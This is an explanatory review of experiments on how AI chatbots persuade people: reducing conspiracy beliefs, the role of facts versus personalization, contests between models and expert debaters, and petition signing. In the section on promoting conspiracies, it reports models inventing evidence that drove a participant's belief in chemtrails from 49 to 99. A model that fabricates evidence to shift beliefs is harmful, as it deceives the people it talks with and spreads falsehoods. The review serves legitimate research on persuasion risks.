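In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in one sentence, and participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who had described an actual conspiracy theory and rated it 50 or above.

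They randomly assigned these people to one of two kinds of conversation. In the treatment group, the model received the person's theory, reasons and rating, and was told to talk them out of the theory. The person's reasons were the opening message, so the model could answer them in its first reply. Three rounds followed, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group talked with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

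In the first experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 percentage points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Of the treated believers, 27.4% finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second experiment, which had a larger sample and slightly different questions, the effect was 12.3 points.

The researchers followed up with people from the first experiment after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. Even if the 14% who didn't reply had all gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. GPT-4o's effect on political opinions, by contrast, fell by about 60% in one month.

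The conversation also reduced belief in conspiracy theories it hadn't covered. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after. Among the theories a person had believed at the start, average belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. The fall among the controls was probably drift towards the middle of the scale, which leaves about six points attributable to the conversation. In the second experiment, treated participants were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, but not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it.

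To find out whether the model had persuaded people with falsehoods, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from a sample of conversations. The fact-checker rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false.

All these figures come from the original version of the paper. In 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers told the journal they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Their corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, appeared in September 2026. Its main analyses cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original paper. The researchers still find a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The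 political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

### Answering a person's own evidence

Suppose somebody thinks NASA faked the moon landings because the American flag seems to wave where there is no wind. In a later experiment, a model supplied the explanation that a horizontal rod along the flag's top edge held it out. This explanation is equally relevant whatever the believer's age or party, but it would do little for someone who has never thought about the flag and doubts the landings because of the radiation around the Earth.

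This kind of personalization requires telling the model which theory a person believes and why, but not their age, party or personality. In the political experiments, the researchers chose the issue, so even a generic message was about the right subject. Here each participant chose the subject, so the model could hardly have argued without being told what it was. Some of the tailoring therefore consists only of addressing the right theory, which a generic leaflet about that theory would also do.

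Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that the rest of the tailoring also mattered. People who share a theory often believe it for different reasons, and "canned" rebuttals may fail because they don't address those reasons. But the 2024 experiments didn't test this, because the control group received no rebuttal.

### Taking the conversation apart

Two years later, the same researchers tried removing parts of the treatment to see which ones it needed. In the first experiment of Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, 1,290 believers talked to GPT-4 in one of eight conditions:

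| Condition | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the model argues as in 2024 | 10.9 pp |
| Just-the-Facts | The model informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 pp |
| Concise | The model keeps its replies short | 13.8 pp |
| Adversarial | Participants are told that the exchange is a debate | 11.9 pp |
| Overt | Participants learn in advance that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 pp |
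| Abstracted Summary | The sentence they rate omits their own evidence | 13.3 pp |
| Belief-First | They rate their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 pp |
| No Facts | The model may not use evidence, counterarguments or reasoning | 3.8 pp |

Only the No Facts condition differed clearly from the baseline. The first experiment had no control group, so the measured drops in belief include any that would have happened anyway. In the second experiment, belief in the control group fell by 1.4 points. If the same drop would have occurred in the first, the baseline conversation lowered belief by about 9.5 points and the No Facts conversation by about 2.4, so forbidding evidence and reasoning would have removed roughly three-quarters of the effect.

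The Abstracted Summary condition addresses a possible flaw in the 2024 experiments. The sentence that people rated often included their own evidence, so they could lower their rating after conceding one detail while still believing the theory. When the researchers left the evidence out, belief fell just as much.

The other results show that no single feature accounts for most of the effect, but they can't rule out smaller contributions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, which is over half of the baseline effect. A friendly tone and an appearance of neutrality might each add two points, and the experiment could miss both.

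Models in the No Facts condition still told people that their theory was false, then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of their first messages, they asked the person to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. They made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

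Costello and colleagues describe facts as necessary and central to how these conversations work, but they acknowledge that the No Facts instruction removed several things at once, including sources, precision and logical argument. It also prevented the model from answering the believer's evidence. Without counterarguments, a model can't explain why the flag seemed to wave, however much it knows about the person's reasons. The condition therefore shows that a conversation about someone's theory achieves little without facts and reasoning, but it leaves open how much the same facts would achieve if they hadn't been selected for that person.

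The researchers also compared conversations within the experiment and found that belief fell further when the model's first message relied more on factual rebuttal or on sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made no detectable difference. When people whose belief had fallen explained what persuaded them, most mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims. Both findings fit the main result but are weaker evidence, because a model may produce good evidence more easily against theories that people hold loosely, and people don't always know what changed their minds.

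In the second experiment, 903 believers had the full conversation, this time with GPT-5.2, read a single message, or discussed something unrelated. The message responded to the theory and reasons each person had given beforehand, but they couldn't reply to it. Relative to the control group, the conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points and the message by 10.3. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%, so most of the persuasion doesn't depend on the back-and-forth.

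### Does knowing a believer's values help?

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, added a second kind of personalization, based on people's values. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One version of the model, called information-tailored, received the person's claims about fraud and the reasons behind them. The values-tailored version also received a summary of what the person had written about their values, with instructions to fit its arguments to those values without revealing that it knew them. A third version could say that the theory was false but, like the models in the No Facts condition, was instructed not to argue with evidence or reasons.

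In the first of the two experiments in *Dialogues on Democracy*, people rated how likely it was that fraud had changed the 2020 election result. Compared with the version of the model that couldn't use reasons, the information-tailored version lowered this belief by 3.7 points and the values-tailored version by 2.4. Confidence in the person's own specific claim fell by 4.1 and 2.2 points respectively. The paper reports no significant difference between the two kinds of tailoring.

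Because both models had the person's evidence, the difference between them measures what knowledge of values adds. On the main question, this knowledge changed the effect by −1.3 points (95% confidence interval about −3.8 to +1.2), which is reasonable evidence against a gain of two points. Similarly, moral reframing did slightly worse than the basic prompt in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations. Perhaps appeals to values replace some of the evidence.

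A second experiment included a control group that talked about cats and dogs. Compared with that group, the information-tailored conversation lowered belief in decisive fraud by 3.6 points and confidence in the person's own claim by 4.4 points. The version without reasons had no detectable effect on either. These effects are much smaller than the one reported in 2024, a 10.6-point drop in belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 election. Some of the gap may be because Hopkins and colleagues recruited through Lucid, a survey company whose respondents tend to be less attentive, and because another election was approaching. For some beliefs and audiences, the reduction is likely to be smaller than the quoted 12 to 17 points.

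### The missing comparison

A clean test of tailoring to evidence would compare two groups of people who believe the same theory. The same model would write both groups rebuttals of the same length. It would know the theory for both groups but know each person's reasons for only one. None of these experiments did this, and in November 2026 *Just the Facts* still listed varying the personalization as future research.

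Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) came closest to explaining why these conversations reduced belief in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran two experiments, one within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other about a week after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In all, 1,514 people who suspected a conspiracy talked with a Gemini model that argued against their theory, read a list of 15 fact-checked points about the event, or debated the merits of cats and dogs.

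| Event | Conversation compared with control | Conversation compared with fact list |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Trump | −7.0 pp | −5.6 pp |
| Murder of Kirk | −7.5 pp | −6.5 pp |

The list lowered belief by only 1.0 to 1.4 points, the difference between the two columns. It gave the known facts about the shooting without arguing against a theory, and readers couldn't ask questions. A generic rebuttal, such as a page headed "Why the shooting was not staged", might have done much better. The gap of about six points therefore combines the effects of tailoring, argument and conversation, and the experiments can't separate them.

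These experiments also show that a model can reduce belief in a conspiracy theory without many facts. When the researchers questioned people about the assassination attempt on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, and argued more for caution when little is known and for the need for credible sources. It still lowered belief nearly as much as in the conversations about Kirk, where more evidence was available. Good reasoning about a lack of evidence can apparently persuade people too, at least while a theory is new.

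Comparisons with older research don't settle the question either. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) cite a meta-analysis in which attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs had an average standardized effect of 0.16, while their own effects were 1.15 and 0.79. But much of the earlier research tested people who may not have believed the theory, so their belief may have had little room to fall. Standardizing also divides the effect by the spread of opinion, which is artificially narrow when everyone starts above 50. In the baseline condition of *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation was 15.6 points before the conversation and 24.6 afterwards, so the 10.9-point fall in belief is 0.70 standard deviations by the first measure but only 0.44 by the second.

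A more recent meta-analysis, by Stasielowicz, covered about 28,000 people and many kinds of intervention, most of them without AI. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*, effects were larger when the arguments addressed the specific belief the researchers measured. Arguments that scrutinized details such as dates and numbers also worked better than general encouragement to be sceptical. These findings support matching a rebuttal to the theory, which one good article per theory could do, but they don't show that two believers in the same theory need different articles.

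Plain information can also work better than the fact list did. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that presenting many accurate, balanced facts about elections raised Republicans' confidence in them, and that the effect lasted, although earlier factual treatments had failed. Some "canned" debunking may therefore have failed because it contained too little information, rather than because it wasn't tailored.

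### Were people just being polite?

Participants are paid, and most can guess that the researcher hopes the chatbot will talk them out of their theory. If they lower their ratings just to please the researcher, the results will exaggerate how much their beliefs changed. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

Participants in the Overt condition of *Just the Facts* were told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. This made the researchers' aim obvious, which should have increased any demand effect, where people report less belief out of politeness. Belief fell by 9.1 points, slightly less than in the baseline. However, the warning may have made some people resist, which could have hidden some politeness among the others.

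Participants in the No Facts condition also talked with an AI that told them their theory was false, so they had about as much reason to please the researchers, but their belief fell by only 3.8 points. So politeness and drift together can explain at most about a third of the fall in the baseline condition, unless participants were polite only after hearing good arguments.

Delayed measurements also help, because somebody who was only being polite has little reason to keep it up two months later. People may still remember their earlier answer and want to be consistent, but questions about a different event avoid that problem. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a second gunman was caught on his property. People who had talked with the model about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. In the follow-up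 to the Kirk experiment, however, the conversation had no significant effect on suspicions about a later mass shooting at a church, and its effect on other conspiracy beliefs was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that people weren't persuaded mainly because they saw the AI as impartial. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with fairly low trust still moved by about 10.7 points.

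### The same method can spread false beliefs

If facts are what persuade people, true conclusions might have an advantage, because there is more good evidence for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The researchers chose undecided participants so that both sides would start on roughly equal terms.

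One participant began with a confidence of 49 in the theory that the government controls behaviour with chemtrails, chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft. GPT-4o agreed with him and invented supporting evidence. At first he said only that the chemicals seemed to affect more than behaviour, but by the end he was calling on people to stand up to those in power, and his confidence had risen to 99. It fell to 10 after a second conversation corrected the false claims and explained that the trails people see are condensation.

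Most people's beliefs changed much less than his. The table shows the average results of the first three experiments and the share of the model's claims that an automated fact-check rated false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 pp | 12.1 pp | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 pp | 12.9 pp | 22.8% / 4.5% |
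| Told to be accurate | 4.6 pp | 11.0 pp | 5.9% / 4.0% |

When the model was free to lie, arguing for conspiracy theories raised belief about as much as arguing against them lowered it, although fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. They evidently respond to apparent facts, which they can't check during a conversation.

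An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the average rise in belief from promoting conspiracies by more than half (7.3 points), to 4.6 points, and hardly affected debunking. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest. About four points of the reduction therefore came from weaker arguments and three from the model not promoting the theory.

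A rise of 7.8 points is still substantial for a model that made few false claims. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them, so checking each claim separately would not stop a model from misleading people.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Whether a model spreads conspiracy theories thus depends heavily on how its developer trains it.

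Costello and colleagues found some signs that truth has an advantage. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. The scale may explain part of this difference. Someone who starts at 55 can fall 40 points to 15, but has to reach 95, near the top of the scale, to rise by the same amount.

Corrections also worked well. After a model had promoted a theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and another conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it started. But the correction came immediately and included an admission of deception, which real propagandists don't provide.

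People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, in either direction, and those who used it often changed them less. Political identification, religiosity, race and age had no reliable relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. A campaign that knew only such attributes of voters would therefore have struggled to predict who was persuadable, let alone which argument to use on them.

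## Does the amount of information explain how persuasive a model is?

In both the political and the conspiracy conversations, models changed people's minds more when they concentrated on facts. Several researchers have therefore proposed that a model's persuasiveness depends largely on how many factual claims it makes. This could help explain why personal data adds so little, since a model that can give a voter thirty reasons has less need to predict which one would convince her. Conversations with more claims usually persuade more, but no experiment has yet varied only the number of claims.

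### Counting claims

Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "Britain buys gas from Norway" counts as a claim because somebody could look it up, while "we owe it to our grandchildren" doesn't. For their 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o list the checkable claims in each of 668,823 messages. It found 466,769, or about 0.7 per message. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate.

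Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy by hand. GPT-4o's counts correlated with theirs at 0.87, and its accuracy ratings at 0.84. Both correlations are high partly because the researchers chose messages that ranged evenly from no claims to ten and from wholly false to wholly true, and correlations are higher when values are more spread out. A correlation also can't reveal a consistent bias. If GPT-4o listed twice as many claims as a person would in every message, the correlation would still be perfect. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing conditions within a study than for comparing studies that extracted claims in different ways.

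### The pattern across prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims under each of their eight prompts with people's average opinion afterwards. The correlation was 0.77 (0.76 in the preprint), with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99 (0.05 to 0.99 in the preprint), so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. The interval is wide because there are only 32 points to compare, from eight prompts in four sets of conversations.

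Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, ten more claims would add 3 percentage points, about seven times as much as personalization added in the same experiments.

The researchers also estimated how far claims account for the differences among all their conditions, including different models and kinds of training. They compared three ways of predicting people's final opinions:

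- The simplest used only the person's starting opinion and which study they were in.
- Another also used the number of claims to expect in the person's condition.
- The fullest also used the average change of opinion to expect in that condition, which sets an upper limit on what any feature of the conditions could explain.

Adding the number of claims to the simplest prediction of people's final opinions achieved 44% of the improvement that the fullest prediction did. Among models that had their developers' own conversational training, it achieved 75%. These percentages are shares of the differences between conditions. Most of the differences between people come from what they thought beforehand. For example, if the simplest prediction explained 70% of the variation in final opinions and the fullest explained 71%, 44% of the improvement would bring the figure to 70.44%.

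The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so we know the prompts caused the differences in both how many claims the model made and how persuasive it was. But the extra claims may not have caused the extra persuasion, because each prompt also changed other things, such as how much of the conversation the model spent arguing.

### More claims, but a smaller share of them true

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The share was lower when the most persuasive models used the most persuasive prompt:

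| Model | Accurate claims with the information prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5 (study 2) | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5 (study 3) | 72% | 82% |

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version but 12.5 percentage points less accurate. In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, models made 22.5 claims on average and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

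False claims don't seem to be why these models were persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of true ones that support its case.

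People who talked to these models still heard more true claims, as well as more false ones. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, so at 62% accuracy at least 15 were true. With other prompts it made fewer than ten, and fewer than eight of those were true. The information prompt roughly doubled the number of true claims and at least quadrupled the number of false ones.

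### Models against expert persuaders

If making more claims is more persuasive, a model should have an advantage over even very skilled people in a text conversation, because it can write faster than they can type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten UK policies and then discussed it in writing with a human or a model, without knowing which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all used the information prompt.

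The human persuaders were:

- 132 ordinary people from Prolific
- 87 people who had done best in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants
- 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who typically had about 10,000 conversations behind them
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped to choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them

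All but the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its prompt, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be due to chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect, counting the returning debaters twice. The highest of these 318 estimates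 was 9.9 pp, while the models averaged 13.9 pp in the same two experiments.

Earlier comparisons between models and humans had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 people. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09). But the search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, and several comparisons used GPT-3. Seven of the 12 comparisons also used single messages, which gave a model little opportunity to write more than a person.

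When the analysis controlled for the model and the subject, models did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. We would expect this if a model's advantage comes from saying more, but the evidence is weak because the analysis estimated the effects of several features from only 12 results and may have fitted noise.

### Slowing the model down

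To find out where the models' advantage came from, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted some of the AI conversations to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages:

| Persuader | Words per message | Wait for each reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | 13.8 pp |
| Restricted model | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | 9.7 pp |
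| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | about 5 | 9.7 pp |

The restriction removed the model's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The restricted model's conversations had almost as many turns as the unrestricted model's, so the unrestricted model wasn't more persuasive just because it kept people talking.

Participants also rated their conversation partner from 0 to 100. Under the restriction, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by six or seven points. The larger falls for argument and learning suggest that information mattered most, but the amount of information wasn't the only thing that changed.

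The researchers assigned the restriction at random, so we can be confident that it reduced the model's effect by 4.2 pp. But it reduced length, pace and the number of claims together. A long reply may look authoritative whatever it contains. A rapid series of long replies may also leave people less time to think of objections, while a wait of a minute and a half may lose their attention. To separate these causes, an experiment would need one model that writes long replies slowly and another that writes long replies quickly but with few facts.

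The debaters' results also don't fit well with the idea that the number of claims fully explains persuasiveness. The table's figure of about five claims per conversation for them is calculated from their increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%. The restricted model made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. The debaters used roughly 280 words per conversation and the restricted model roughly 350, so judging by these averages alone, the number of words predicts the tie better than the number of claims.

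When the researchers in the same study analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. At the same number of claims, humans were an estimated 1.4 percentage points more persuasive than models (interval −0.1 to +3.0), so they may also have some other advantage that makes up for making fewer claims.

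Each extra claim also seems to add less as the number of claims grows. The unrestricted model made about 25 more claims than the restricted one and was 4.2 pp more persuasive, or 0.17 pp per extra claim. That is little more than half the rate in the 2025 study, where most conversations contained far fewer claims. Even 0.17 pp may be too high, since it attributes the whole difference to the number of claims, and the restriction may have changed other things too.

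### Taking facts away

Removing claims is another way to test whether they matter. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), Lin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, they also tested models that weren't allowed to use facts, and these were much less persuasive, as Costello and colleagues note in *Just the Facts*. In the American experiment, the model arguing for Donald Trump made more inaccurate claims than the one arguing for Kamala Harris. Politeness, factual arguments and personalized replies tended to accompany larger changes of opinion, but these are only correlations, since it may be easier for a model to be polite and responsive with somebody who is already changing their mind.

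Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that banning facts may make a model worse at conversation in general. A model that has to avoid every fact may become vague or evasive, and people may be reacting to that. The same objection applies to the conspiracy conversations in which the model couldn't use facts or reasoning.

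Reducing the number of facts without banning them had no such effect. *Just the Facts* included a condition in which the model was asked for short replies. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 2.7 points more than in the full-length conversations, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. If each claim added 0.30 percentage points to the persuasive effect, as in the political conversations, making 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points, which is outside that interval. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted claims differently and measured different kinds of belief.

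Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on the right counterevidence rather than the number of facts. When told to be brief, their model mostly cut statements of sympathy and common ground and kept its evidence. It also already had each person's reasons for believing the theory, so it may have needed fewer attempts to find a fact that mattered to them.

### Why might more claims persuade more people?

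Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations for the link between claims and persuasion:

- **Added evidence.** Each claim gives the listener a little more reason to agree, so the effects add up.
- **A better chance of a match.** Most claims do nothing for a particular listener, but a longer list is more likely to include the argument that suits her.
- **A sign of strength.** People take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is good, without weighing each one.

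If the match explanation is right, giving more information can substitute for knowing the person. A model that has been told a voter opposes net zero because of her heating bill can go straight to insulation grants. Without that information, it can mention jobs, air quality, gas imports, flooding and insulation grants, and its answer will still include the argument that addresses her concern.

A simple calculation shows how quickly volume could make personal data redundant. Suppose each claim independently has a probability p of being one that persuades this listener. The chance that at least one of n claims does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose also that knowing the listener doubles p from 10% to 20%:

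| Claims made | Chance of a match without knowing her | Chance when knowing her | Gain from knowing her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 26 points |
| 12 | 72% | 93% | 21 points |
| 37 | 98% | almost 100% | 2 points |

Knowing the listener helps a great deal when a persuader makes five claims, but hardly at all when it makes 37, as the unrestricted models did. The match explanation therefore predicts that personalization should be most useful when a persuader can make only a few points.

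So far, the evidence doesn't show that personalization helps more when a model has room for only a few claims. Conversations in the 2025 political study contained only 5.6 claims on average, and personal data still added less than half a point. Static messages of about 200 words have room for even fewer claims, and personalizing them hasn't produced a reliable gain in political persuasion. Either people differ too little in which arguments persuade them for matching to matter, or the models couldn't tell from the data which argument to use.

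The sign-of-strength explanation makes a prediction about durability, because opinions tend to last less well when people form them without much thought. If listeners were merely impressed by the number of claims, the models' effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, who made fewer. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations:

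| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect five to ten months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |

At the later measurement, 14% of the models' effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect, so there is no sign that the models' effect faded faster. However, both later estimates are too imprecise to show that a larger share of the models' effect lasted. The models were still more persuasive than the humans, although their lead shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points.

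The added-evidence explanation fits these results most easily, if people can't tell good evidence from bad. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how far listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners may have treated every plausible claim as a small piece of evidence.

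Asking people for their opinion after every message would help distinguish the two explanations. If each claim persuades a little, opinion should move in many small steps, but if one argument has to match the listener's reasons, each person's opinion should jump once, at a different point for different people. A stronger test would randomly vary both the number of claims and whether the model knows the listener's reasons, because only the matching explanation predicts that this knowledge helps less as the number of claims grows.

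### Telling a model to use more facts can backfire

Two experiments by Chen and colleagues are the main evidence against a general rule that more information makes a model more persuasive. The experiments took place in August and November 2025 and involved 19,145 Americans. Models argued about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and about lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The models received either a plain instruction to persuade or an information prompt, which in the first experiment was exactly the one from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study.

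The table shows the increase in the share of people who took the model's side, compared with a group that received no persuasion. The figures are percentages of people, not points on an opinion scale.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
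| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive. The evidence is stronger for GPT. GPT-4.1's drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and GPT-5's drop in a separate experiment was even larger. The gains for Claude and Grok in August were smaller than their margins of error. Across all the models, the information prompt had no advantage.

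One reason for the conflict with the earlier study may be that newer models give plenty of facts without being asked, so asking for more adds less. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same policy positions. The comparison isn't controlled, because the lower figure is an average that includes much weaker models.

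That can't explain why GPT-5 became so much worse. Chen and colleagues used one language model to identify ten strategies in a sample of the conversations, and another to rate every conversation for each strategy. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative. People also changed their opinions more in conversations with more of these appeals, so the information prompt may have replaced an effective strategy. But the model may also have made the appeals mainly to people who were already agreeing with it, in which case the appeals were a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

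Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Each extra point on a 1-to-5 rating of this strategy was associated with a change of 0.007 points on a five-point opinion scale (interval −0.013 to +0.026), a precise null result. However, the rating measures how prominent sources and statistics were, not how many claims the model made. A model may also cite more evidence when a listener resists, which would hide a real benefit.

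Both sets of results could hold for the models tested. Hackenburg and colleagues gave every model in the expert study the information prompt, so we can't tell from that study whether GPT-5.4 would have done better without it.

### Changing opinions and prompting action

Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. Compared with a conversation about something else, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

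The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective at getting signatures. It still had a large effect, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

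The pattern is the same for how much people said they had learned. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and prompt. Reported learning had a correlation of 0.87 with increased support for the petition, but −0.15 with signing it. The correlations in the second experiment were almost identical.

One reason may be that opinions and actions changed in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. Someone who already agrees with a petition about child poverty doesn't need many more facts about it, but may need encouragement to sign.

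The researchers also found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. They warn that comparisons based only on opinions, including those between personalized and generic messages, may be misleading about behaviour. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. With only eight strategies, their estimated correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to +0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

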